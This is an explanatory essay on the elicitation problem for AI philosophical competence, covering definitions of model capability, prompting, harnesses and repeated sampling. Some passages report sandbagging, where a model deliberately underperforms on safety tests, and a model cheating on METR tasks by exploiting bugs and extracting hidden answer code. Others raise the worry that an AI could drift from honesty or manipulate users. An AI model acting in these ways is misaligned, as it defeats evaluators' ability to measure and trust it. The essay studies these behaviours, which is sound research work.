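# The elicitation problem for AI philosophical competence

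## What it means to ask an AI for good philosophy

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a huge quantity of it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them philosophical questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, whether a perfect copy of a person would be that person, and whether the chatbot itself is conscious. The answers are usually fluent, but it is much harder to tell how good they are, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against.

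When a model's answer to a philosophical question looks weak, the model may be unable to reason well about the question, or the prompt may have failed to bring out an ability it has. The answer may also be good, and the reader failed to see it. The elicitation problem for philosophical competence is the difficulty of telling which of these has happened, and of getting a better answer if the model can give one.

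### How a model comes by its answers

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. It assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual continuation becomes a little more probable. The text includes journal articles, but also student essays, sermons and arguments between strangers on forums. To predict how a careful paper on free will continues, the model needs some understanding of how careful people argue about free will. Predicting a muddled post requires anticipating its confusions, and the training does not reward the model for replacing them with better reasoning. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) conclude that more powerful models should have greater philosophical abilities, but that it might take some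 effort to elicit good philosophical reasoning, since the pretraining text presumably contains both good and bad examples.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model. They train it further on examples of the answers they want, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score answers to a maths problem by checking the result. For a question about personal identity, there is nothing to check an answer against, so a judge (a person or a model) has to rate it. Either way, fine-tuning changes which of the many styles of reasoning in the pretraining text the model uses by default.

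The answer also depends on the user's prompt. The model continues from whatever text it has received, so the wording affects which of many possible ways it answers. A bare "Do humans have free will?" tends to produce a survey of the standard positions. The same model, unchanged, may give a better answer if the prompt asks for the weakest premise in one particular argument and includes a few examples of sharp criticism. Cooper and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had models rate philosophical critiques. With worked examples in the prompt, the models reasoned much more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, of their mistakes.

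Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools, repeated sampling (drawing many answers and keeping the best) or light further training. Repeated sampling requires someone who can pick out the best answer, which is hard in philosophy.

### Questions without an answer key

Ask a model to factor a number and anyone can check the result by multiplying. The factors are ground truth, an independently established correct answer against which to score a response. Philosophy mostly offers nothing of the sort, and Cooper and colleagues build a definition around the lack. A conceptual question, in their sense, has two properties:

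- Nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer, and there is no widely accepted method for settling the question.
- People can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Conceptual questions include whether humans have free will and whether utilitarianism (roughly, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall) is the best moral theory. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, is not a conceptual question. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for more than 160 years, but they agree that a proof would settle it, as would finding a zero where the conjecture rules one out. Nobody can say what would settle the question of free will in the same way. Many practical questions are mixtures. For example, we can use proof to settle whether a set of axioms for a voting rule is consistent, but whether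 a voting rule ought to satisfy them is a conceptual question.

Philosophical competence, then, is skill in making, judging and revising arguments on questions like these. It can't mean reaching the right conclusion, because testing it would then require knowing whether utilitarianism is true, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree about which models were any good. They might well agree on how good an argument is. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it struggles where the amounts of good at stake are infinite. As Cooper and colleagues point out, this objection is sensible whatever one thinks of utilitarianism, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only talking about finite cases.

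Two critiques in their dataset share the conclusion that an argument fails, but differ greatly in the quality of their reasoning. The argument claims to derive a moral "ought" from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the first critique, the opening premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can report a belief without sharing it. According to the second, the "ought" is in the other premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true implies that whatever she thinks we ought to do, we ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

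The three raters all worked on the project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Raters also do not always agree so closely. Four raters scored the strength of one critique of approval voting from 0.55 to 0.94, although their overall scores for it fell between 0.27 and 0.35.

### Where the problem was stated

The worry predates chatbots, and much of it comes from Wei Dai, whom the research organisation Forethought introduces as a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk, lists a July 2010 post of his on the subject in its *Meta-Philosophy* index. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai described philosophy as what people do with confusing questions, or with questions they have no other established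 method for, which is half of the definition above. He also warned that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste most of what the future could hold.

In September 2023 he published *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, largely a lament that almost nobody else was working on making AIs philosophically competent. He summarised the positions of four people he knew. One thought the job wouldn't be very hard and had an idea for doing it, but was too busy to publish it.

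In the discussion that followed, a reader asked him why language models should be expected to be worse at philosophy when they keep proving competent at a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Dai wasn't sure that they would be worse, but he thought it very risky to count on their being good at it by default. His first reason was essentially the elicitation problem. People do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy, so even if a model has learned to do it well, it is unclear how users or developers will know how to prompt it for good philosophy, or which philosophers to tell it to emulate.

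Dai's evidence that people can't recognise good philosophy was the popularity of "two-boxing" among professional philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. Two-boxers take both because the contents are already fixed. Dai treats this as a mistake, but plenty of philosophers think it is correct and have serious arguments for it, which makes it an awkward example. It raises two problems for judging AI philosophy, and solving one would not solve the other. A judge who marked down every model that two-boxed would be grading conclusions rather than reasoning. But if Dai is right, a judge drawn at random from the profession has a fair chance of rewarding the wrong reasoning.

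Dai also took seriously the possibility that there would be nothing to elicit. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024) compares philosophy with hands, which the image generators of the time often drew with four or six fingers. Hands made up a small part of the training images, and most of those were poor. Dai argues that good examples of philosophy are likewise scarce and make up a small share of the text, and that much of what is labeled "philosophy" is unhelpful. Developers could at least take more photographs of hands and see at a glance whether a generated picture was right, and neither is as easy with philosophy. His low opinion of models' philosophical ability dates from early 2024 and is no guide to current systems, but philosophical output is still hard to check.

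LessWrong's index lists an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy from April 2024, with $25,000 in prizes. At about the same time, the phrase "elicitation problem" turned up on the forum in connection with philosophy, during an argument over the Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe, a theory of everything by the self-taught thinker Chris Langan. One reader with a doctorate in programming languages spot-checked whether the theory's "generative grammar" was a grammar and decided that it was not (*Comment on ‘The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe’*, 2024). Others defended Langan. One participant thought the argument looked like a preview of life with superintelligent AI, with people desperately trying to evaluate elaborate philosophical constructs from a source that may or may not be competent.

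Another commenter suggested, perhaps as a joke, that developers could train AIs to give answers that sound plausible. Dai objected that this would make competence even harder to detect. The commenter replied with a list of alternatives, including training an AI in an environment where doing good philosophy is useful for something else. The commenter wrote that this might in principle make the AI capable, but would leave the separate problem of eliciting that ability unsolved.

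A longer treatment, Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, separates being able to do philosophy well from being disposed to do it, and calls the latter "just another elicitation problem". Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but wrote it in a personal capacity. In his view, philosophers take a concept that works well enough in familiar cases and ask how it applies to unfamiliar ones. For example, a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, then tests the proposal on cases where someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. The philosopher adjusts the theory to fit intuitions about such cases, or the intuitions to fit the theory, until the two roughly agree. Machine learning has a similar problem, since a model trained on one range of inputs has to do something sensible with inputs outside that range.

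There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to new cases. Carlsmith asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that existing moral practice contains a single right answer. People may still care a great deal that their concepts are extended in their way, even if they can't describe it. This is why he writes of "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, rather than "good" or "correct" philosophy.

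People disagree about what counts as good philosophy. A commenter on Dai's post about hands imagined a model that wrote all its philosophy like Jacques Derrida. Philosophers in the analytic tradition, which prizes explicit argument, would call its work bad, and phenomenologists would say the same about a model trained to suit analytic philosophers. Carlsmith grants that "whose version of philosophy?" is an open question and mentions it alongside the familiar "aligned to whom?", but answers neither. Skill in argument therefore works as a standard only among people who roughly agree on what a good argument looks like.

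### What depends on it

Carlsmith looks for philosophical mistakes that, unlike most, might not be survivable, and his main example is manipulation. He thinks it is plausible that people care deeply about not being manipulated, and would still care on reflection, which would make a future in which AIs systematically manipulated humanity a catastrophe. But the concept is vague. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, and emotional rhetoric sometimes is, but nobody has a good account of when. Humans get by with the vague concept partly because their ability to influence each other is modest. A highly capable AI could predict and steer its listeners' responses far better than a parent does with a child or an advertiser with a customer. As a result, much of its behavior would fall outside the cases from which people formed the concept.

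An AI that is unsure whether something counts as manipulation can't always settle the question by asking people. The situation may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as in Carlsmith's example of an interaction with a million bots through some elaborate data structure, or there may not be time. And if the AI can foresee that people will give opposite answers depending on how it presents the question, then choosing the presentation amounts to choosing the answer, so it would have to decide what counts as manipulation before it could ask. The AI therefore has to extend the concept by itself to cases people cannot assess, in ways they would endorse. An AI that could do this well but in practice reasoned in some other way would be no help.

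Honesty raises much the same difficulties. Carlsmith also points to early decisions about space colonisation or global governance, where a wrong answer could become permanent, and to decision theory, because AIs that approached it wrongly might do terrible damage in conflicts and negotiations.

He makes only a limited claim. People don't need subtle philosophy to condemn an AI that kills people, copies itself out of its developers' control or lies about its motives, and those behaviours have the highest stakes. People also don't have to settle consciousness or the foundations of ethics before they build advanced AI, so long as they take the next few steps well. Hard cases also tend to matter less than central ones. For example, if it is unclear whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, whatever makes it unclear probably also makes the pattern less valuable to someone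 who values life.

Carlsmith also argues that an AI's concepts only have to withstand the optimisation pressure that the AI actually puts on them. An AI that behaves honestly without trying to maximise honesty puts less pressure on its concept of honesty than one that does try to maximise it. He rejects the older demand that an AI's concepts hold up under unlimited pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that even a machine built to make paperclips would drift towards borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and its makers did not.

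These limits seem mostly right, though the one about flagrant misbehaviour has a gap, which Carlsmith mentions in a note. An AI might start out committed to honesty, reflect on it, decide that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and begin to deceive people. Preventing the reasoning that led there might take a good deal of philosophical skill, even though recognising the deception as bad takes none.

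A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the subject important but less urgent than regulation and practical safety work, and expected ordinary decent values to be enough to avoid most of the worst outcomes. Carlsmith is somewhat sympathetic to postponing it. He suggests first building AIs that don't go rogue and that help with less delicate tasks, then using them to work on the questions that need more exacting philosophy. Questions about space policy can perhaps wait until then, but he worries that questions about manipulation can't, because the AIs helping with the postponed questions would already be in a position to manipulate the people using them.

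## When a model has an ability it does not show

Carlsmith's distinction between being able to do philosophy and being disposed to do it is easy to apply to people. A sleeping chess player, for example, can still play chess. It is less clear what it means for a program to be able to do something it doesn't do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

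This is a version of an old idea about human beings. Hume and later G. E. Moore wanted to show that people could have acted otherwise even if everything they do is determined. According to Moore, "I could have acted otherwise" means that I would have acted otherwise if I had chosen to. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, calls this the simple conditional analysis and thinks it fails, but it has become a default view in parts of philosophy.

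### What "trying" means for a program

Harding and Sharadin first separate the model from its "background conditions". The model is the function that turns a piece of text into scores for what might come next. The background conditions are the prompt, the sampling method and the harness (the software around the model). In their running example, Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Lighting is like a background condition here, because if he makes mistakes in bad light, he may still have the ability.

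Harding and Sharadin reject the view that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions, though they think most machine-learning researchers assume something like it. Their objection is that success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised which vases are fakes, or he might be sorting them by how worn they are, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, a model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked "What is 23 + 34?" will give the right answer without doing any addition.

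So they add a condition. A model M can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across questions, M reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

Being "directed at" X takes the place of trying, and it doesn't require a will or consciousness. They suggest a test that uses only the model's behaviour. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters for X, and otherwise stay the same. If we replace 23 with 24 in the example above, the model still outputs 57, so it was not adding. An output that passes the test but is wrong is a failed attempt at X.

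The same test works on Bob's objection to Alice's utilitarianism, the one about infinite amounts of good. A model that raises the objection because it is assessing her argument should drop it when she says she means only finite cases, and keep it when we change her name to Carol. A model that raises it every time has probably just learned that people say this about utilitarianism.

The Alice case is easy because nearly everyone agrees which change matters. But philosophers often disagree about whether a rewording has changed an argument. Harding and Sharadin concede that relevance can be hard to judge, and that finding out what an output is directed at may require looking inside the model.

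On their analysis, worked examples in a prompt can get the model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason in writing before it answers makes the attempt more likely to succeed but doesn't affect what it attempts. They think fine-tuning on human ratings mostly changes how often a model attempts a task, not how often its attempts succeed. If that is right, a chatbot that usually gives a polite survey of the positions on free will might still criticise an argument for free will as well as it did before fine-tuning, on the rare occasions when it tries.

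### Which objections carry over from people

The simple conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders might succeed in picking one up if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try, and most of us would say that she can't do it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model fine-tuned so well that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. They offer a repair from the literature on human ability, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it and that it would do X if it tried that action. For a text-only model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

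The repair also covers people who dance well except when they try to, because trying makes them nervous. Similarly, a model might write worse philosophy when told to be profound than when told to referee a paper. Doing well when told to referee is enough for it to count as having the ability.

Something can also block an ability without removing it. A person may be able to break a vase, but not while it is wrapped in thick layers of bubble wrap. Harding and Sharadin treat a filter on a model's outputs the same way. In their view, the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. The same may be true of a chatbot's ability to do philosophy when its operator has told it to give short, neutral answers.

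Jaster also objects that abilities come in degrees, while a conditional is either true or false. On her account, having an ability means succeeding in a large enough proportion of possible situations, and what counts as large enough depends on the context. This objection seems to me the hardest to avoid for models, because "reliably" in Harding and Sharadin's definition also implies a threshold, and they don't set a number. They do note that the threshold depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, a single success may be worrying.

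### Competence and performance

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Harding and Sharadin use the distinction to explain why a bad prompt can lower a model's score without changing its abilities.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply it to a simple kind of reasoning. Their program generates a line of between 4 and 1,024 people, states in random order who is in front in each pair of neighbours, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. It then writes an equivalent version in which some of the statements are reworded, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". The same rule applies at every length, so they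 count a model as competent only if it answers both versions correctly at all of them.

None of their six main models met this standard. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% on the longest lines, where guessing would score 50%, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. When "front" and "behind" became "left" and "right", its accuracy on the original versions across all lengths fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, was almost perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people when allowed to reason at length. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original versions and 65% on their equivalents. That test also changed the mix of wordings, so line length may not be the only cause of the drop.

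Jiang and Zhai note that a finite test can show that a model fails their condition, but can't prove that it would meet the condition in every case. A model can also answer all their questions correctly without following the chain, because a single statement about the person at either end is enough to answer each one.

When a harmless rewording flips GPT-4.1's answer, Jiang and Zhai count this against its competence. On Harding and Sharadin's test, the flip suggests that the model was not directed at the ordering task in the first place, so their procedure discards the answer. On their account, GPT-5.4 has the ability at lengths up to 1,024 because it reliably succeeds under some conditions, even though it scored only 77.1% on the original versions without reasoning. Their account is more useful for someone trying to elicit better philosophy. But a model that spots an equivocation in one wording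 and misses it in another shouldn't be checking arguments unsupervised, whatever it can do with the ideal prompt. Harding and Sharadin partly agree, saying we should be wary of ability claims when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions.

In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) go further and doubt whether base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning, are attempting to answer at all. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, followed by explanations of the mistake. If a base model outputs "C", the likely continuation might be "This is incorrect because...". A program that reads the "C" and marks it wrong has not measured the model's reasoning.

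One study tested 13 base models on two kinds of prompt, with 7,600 prompts of each kind. A valid prompt reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". An invalid prompt has "Sam made dinner" as its second sentence, which does not imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models tended to complete both kinds with the statement about the other person, concluding that Sam made dinner in the first case and that Ann had lunch in the second. A crude rule that finds the name that has appeared only once and copies what came after it produces both the valid and the invalid conclusions.

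Chan and colleagues object to saying that the models commit a common fallacy, because a fallacy is a failed attempt at a valid inference and nobody has shown that the model was attempting one. I think that's correct, but it also means that the experiment is no evidence that the models lack logical ability. The prompts never asked for a valid conclusion. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

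Chan and colleagues think fine-tuning largely solves the problem because it trains the model only on successful responses, so a wrong answer afterwards is more likely to mean that the model lacks the ability. That is less reassuring in philosophy, where someone has to decide which responses are successful.

### A working definition from 2021

AI safety researchers needed a definition they could use before philosophers wrote about the question. Barnes, in *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, took one from the paper on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. A model is capable of task X if it has the capacity to perform X, even if that capacity is latent, and either of two things is enough to show this:

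- Someone can get it to perform X by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, by editing its internals, or by another technique that harnesses latent capabilities without adding new ones.
- There is another task Y that the model can do, and we know that it needs to do X in order to do Y.

Under one definition, intended for detecting misalignment, a model is misaligned if it could give the answer the user wanted and could tell which answer that was, but gives a worse one. For example, a model would be misaligned if it could write careful philosophy and could tell that the user wanted it, but wrote something glib.

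A companion piece, *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models*, includes "Distinguishing real wisdom from things that sound superficially wise/reasonable" in a list of things that the largest models probably couldn't do. The list also includes mental arithmetic with more than a few digits, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but the item about wisdom shows that people saw this difficulty early.

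A commenter doubted that the second condition was usable without looking inside the model. We can't learn from inputs and outputs alone that a model needs X to do Y, because it may be using a larger piece of knowledge that implies X without being able to separate X out. The commenter expected that if a model could do X, prompting or fine-tuning would normally get it to do X, which would make the second condition redundant.

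Another participant replied that this might not always work. The part of the model that solves X might feed into the part that makes plans but have no connection to the part that produces output. People have similar subconscious knowledge that helps them get things done but that they can't report or train themselves to report. The commenter found this mostly plausible, but pointed out that doing arithmetic and outputting arithmetic are different tasks, so showing that a model can do the first doesn't show that it can do the second.

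### Four philosophical cases

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Discuss whether we have free will (1,500 words)" and writes an average student essay. It may have inferred that this is coursework. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats such cases mathematically. When a prompt only partly specifies the task, the best a model can do is average over the tasks it might be:

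P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

where the sum runs over all the tasks consistent with the prompt. If the wording makes a student essay nine times as likely as a journal article, the model will mostly write student essays. Should a better prompt reliably produce better arguments, both definitions say that the model had the ability all along.

If a model shows an ability only when the prompt changes, that is not always a sign of misalignment. Barnes counts it as obvious misalignment if the model does much better with a prompt that gives no more information about the task, meaning one that wouldn't help a human do better. "Write for specialists and attack the weakest premise" would help a human too, so if that instruction improves the answer, the first prompt was just a poor description of what the user wanted. If the improvement comes from presenting the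 same question as a text to continue, the earlier poor performance is harder to blame on the user.

In the second case, a model gives one excellent objection in a hundred tries. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, since a model can memorise particular examples, and that one failure is weak evidence of its absence. Harding and Sharadin make the first point with an imaginary program that picks every word fragment at random. It would eventually produce a brilliant objection, but nobody would say it can do philosophy. The program would need vastly longer than the age of the universe, though, so a model that succeeds one time in a hundred on questions it hasn't seen has something the random program lacks.

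How useful a rare good answer is depends on who picks it out. If each try has a 1% chance of success, a hundred tries contain at least one success about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and three hundred do about 95% of the time. If a judge can recognise a success, the model and judge together have a fairly reliable ability. I would say the model alone has the ability to a low degree, which fits Jaster's account better than a yes-or-no definition. How good the model is also depends on what the other ninety-nine answers were. If they were attempts to state a strong objection, the model is bad at stating one, but if they were summaries of the literature, it might be much better than 1% suggests.

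The third case compares a model that improves after ten examples with one that needs ten thousand. Intuitively, ten examples draw out an ability the model already has, while ten thousand teach it a new one. The amount of data doesn't separate the two under the 2021 definition, because even ten thousand examples of a thousand words each come to ten million words, which is tiny beside the trillions in a large pretraining set. The definition also requires that the technique not add new capabilities, but whether it does is what we are trying to find out. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* likewise treats very large fine-tuning runs as teaching new capabilities, which leaves a wide range of intermediate cases unclassified.

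We can make the line more precise by asking what the training changed. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes fine-tuning as sometimes adding a "wrapper" around a capability the model already has. If applying the wrapper to that capability's output gives the right answer throughout the new task, the capability is "strongly relevant" to the task, and the model has little left to learn from fine-tuning. Otherwise the capability is only "weakly relevant", though it can still raise the score. For instance, a model that can recognise confident, well-organised prose might use this ability to predict which critiques the raters liked, and then do badly on critiques from a different source.

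*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) instead measures how accessible an ability is. A soft prompt is a sequence of numbers that correspond to no particular words. An algorithm adjusts the numbers, leaving the model fixed, until the model performs the task. The shorter the sequence that works, the more accessible the ability. Repeating a single word fragment was easily accessible, while chess continued to benefit from hundreds of positions in the sequence. Accessibility is therefore a matter of degree, and there is no obvious length at which a soft prompt stops drawing out an existing ability and starts teaching a new one.

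For philosophy, I would put more weight on which areas improve. If ten examples of good criticism in ethics improve a model's criticism in metaphysics, they can hardly have taught it the metaphysics. Ten thousand examples that improve only its criticism in ethics probably taught it something about ethics. A broad improvement after ten thousand examples would be hard to classify, because the training could have taught a general skill. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, and they treat its success as indirect evidence about the old one if the fine-tuning took few resources.

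In the last case, a model applies a distinction correctly but can't state it. For example, it might never confuse "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline" with "Bertie ought to marry Madeline" when it assesses arguments, but give a muddled answer when asked what the difference is. Chomsky's speakers similarly follow rules of grammar that few of them could write down. The simplest description is that applying the distinction and stating it are two tasks, and the model can do one of them. We can't conclude that the model "knows" the distinction, as the second condition in the 2021 definition might suggest, because, as the commenter saw, it may be using something else that gives the same results in the cases we tried. Philosophical competence also includes revising arguments when challenged, which is difficult for anyone who can't say what distinction they are relying on.

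### Can a claim of hidden ability be refuted?

All of this makes it suspiciously easy to defend the claim that a model has the ability. If the model writes bad philosophy, a defender can blame the prompt. If a hundred prompts fail, the next might work. If every prompt fails, perhaps the model wasn't trying, or perhaps its knowledge has no connection to its output. A sceptic can reasonably complain that no result would ever count against the claim.

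The complaint is correct about the unrestricted claim, which by definition means that under some background conditions the model succeeds on nearly all the questions it tries to answer. To refute this, we would have to test every possible set of conditions, and there is no end of them. Refuting it is even harder if we can discard failures by counting them as non-attempts. Strictly speaking, we can't prove the claim either, because we would have to ask every question.

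The claim that a model has a hidden ability is hard to refute, but each failed attempt to elicit the ability makes the claim less likely. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models* suggests that if a model is trained on a reward for doing something and still doesn't do it, that is about the best evidence available that it can't. Anyone who still believes the model has the ability should be able to explain why the training didn't bring it out.

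The better reply is to state the ability relative to a method and a budget. For example, an evaluator could claim that, with ten worked examples, a hundred samples and a particular judge to choose among them, the model produces an objection that specialists rate as strong for at least half of a set of new arguments. A single well-run test could disprove this claim. Evaluators of other abilities already reason roughly this way when they conclude that probably nobody else could get much better performance from the same model for much less money. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the difficulty of eliciting an ability might be measured by how much computation it takes to bring it out through fine-tuning, and the length of a soft prompt could serve the same purpose.

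Even these measurements leave some uncertainty. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* notes that it isn't always clear how much longer training would improve a prompt, so a failure may only mean that training stopped too soon. A claim relative to a budget also doesn't cover what someone with ten times the budget could do. This matters a great deal if the ability is dangerous, but less if we want help with philosophy, because an ability that no one has the budget to draw out won't help anybody.

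## Drawing out hidden ability when answers can be checked

Most of what researchers know about elicitation comes from multiple-choice questions, programming problems and puzzle games. These have correct answers, so researchers can check whether a model gets more of them right after a new prompt or some extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model does when simply asked and how well it does under the best available elicitation.

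A model may perform below its ability by accident, for example because the prompt was unclear or the software around the model discarded its notes. But it might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities. Developers rely partly on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a model could pass by hiding a dangerous ability. That worry motivated many of the experiments below, though their methods can also correct accidental underperformance.

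### Prompts and worked examples

The simplest method is to change only the prompt. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) measured how often chatbots asked a clarifying question when given vague requests. Qwen3.5-27B asked one for only 1.6% of the requests whose purpose was unclear, but for 38.4% when a prompt encouraged questions. The prompt can hardly have taught the model how to ask a question, so the model must already have had the ability. But the gains from prompting soon levelled off, and a prompt that makes a model ask more often doesn't teach it which questions are worth asking.

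Worked examples have less predictable effects. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, told four models to underperform on purpose, then tried to restore their normal performance. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from about 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%.

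Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model that scores well below that either isn't giving answers in the expected form or is avoiding right answers that it can identify. If Mistral-24B was avoiding right answers, the worked examples lowered its score but gave better evidence that it could answer the questions.

Another trick, called prefilling, is to write the first few words of the answer and let the model continue. It raised Qwen3-32B to about 68% but lowered a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 47% to 42%. The researchers could not have predicted from the prompts alone which of these would help, so they had to try them and check the scores.

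### The harness

When a task takes many steps, the harness determines what the model can see at each step. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

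ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

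The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is worth comparing them row by row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better at the "none" setting than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. It was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run against $26,000. (Oddly, a little reasoning did worse than none with the Standard harness.)

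OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

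Gains from a better harness are easily mistaken for gains from a better model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The 99.9% result is the better guide to what Astra can do, at least on Harding and Sharadin's definition, since reliable success with one harness is enough. The Provider Adapter gave Astra a better memory of its own thinking but no hints about the games.

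A harness can also supply part of the ability. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and search programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That seems right, but the distinction between model and tools isn't sharp, since memory is a kind of tool too.

### Repeated sampling, and what the scorer counts

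Repeated sampling draws many answers from the same model with the same prompt. When answers can be checked, a program can pick out a correct one, for instance by running each attempt at a programming problem against tests.

The method fails if the model succeeds so rarely that no practical number of samples contains a success. It also fails if the checking program accepts some wrong answers, because each extra sample is another chance to produce one of them.

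AI agents often use a scorer in much the same way without being set up to do so. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mentions that agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. This is fine if the scorer measures the right thing. But a model may also learn to get a high score without doing the task, and then the result depends on what the evaluator decides to count as success.

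METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem while measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

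METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard method, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

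METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with solving problems it bypassed. Discarding those attempts fits Harding and Sharadin's definition best, since a model searching hidden files for the answer isn't attempting the task. But discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

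METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A different prompt might therefore have changed all three estimates.

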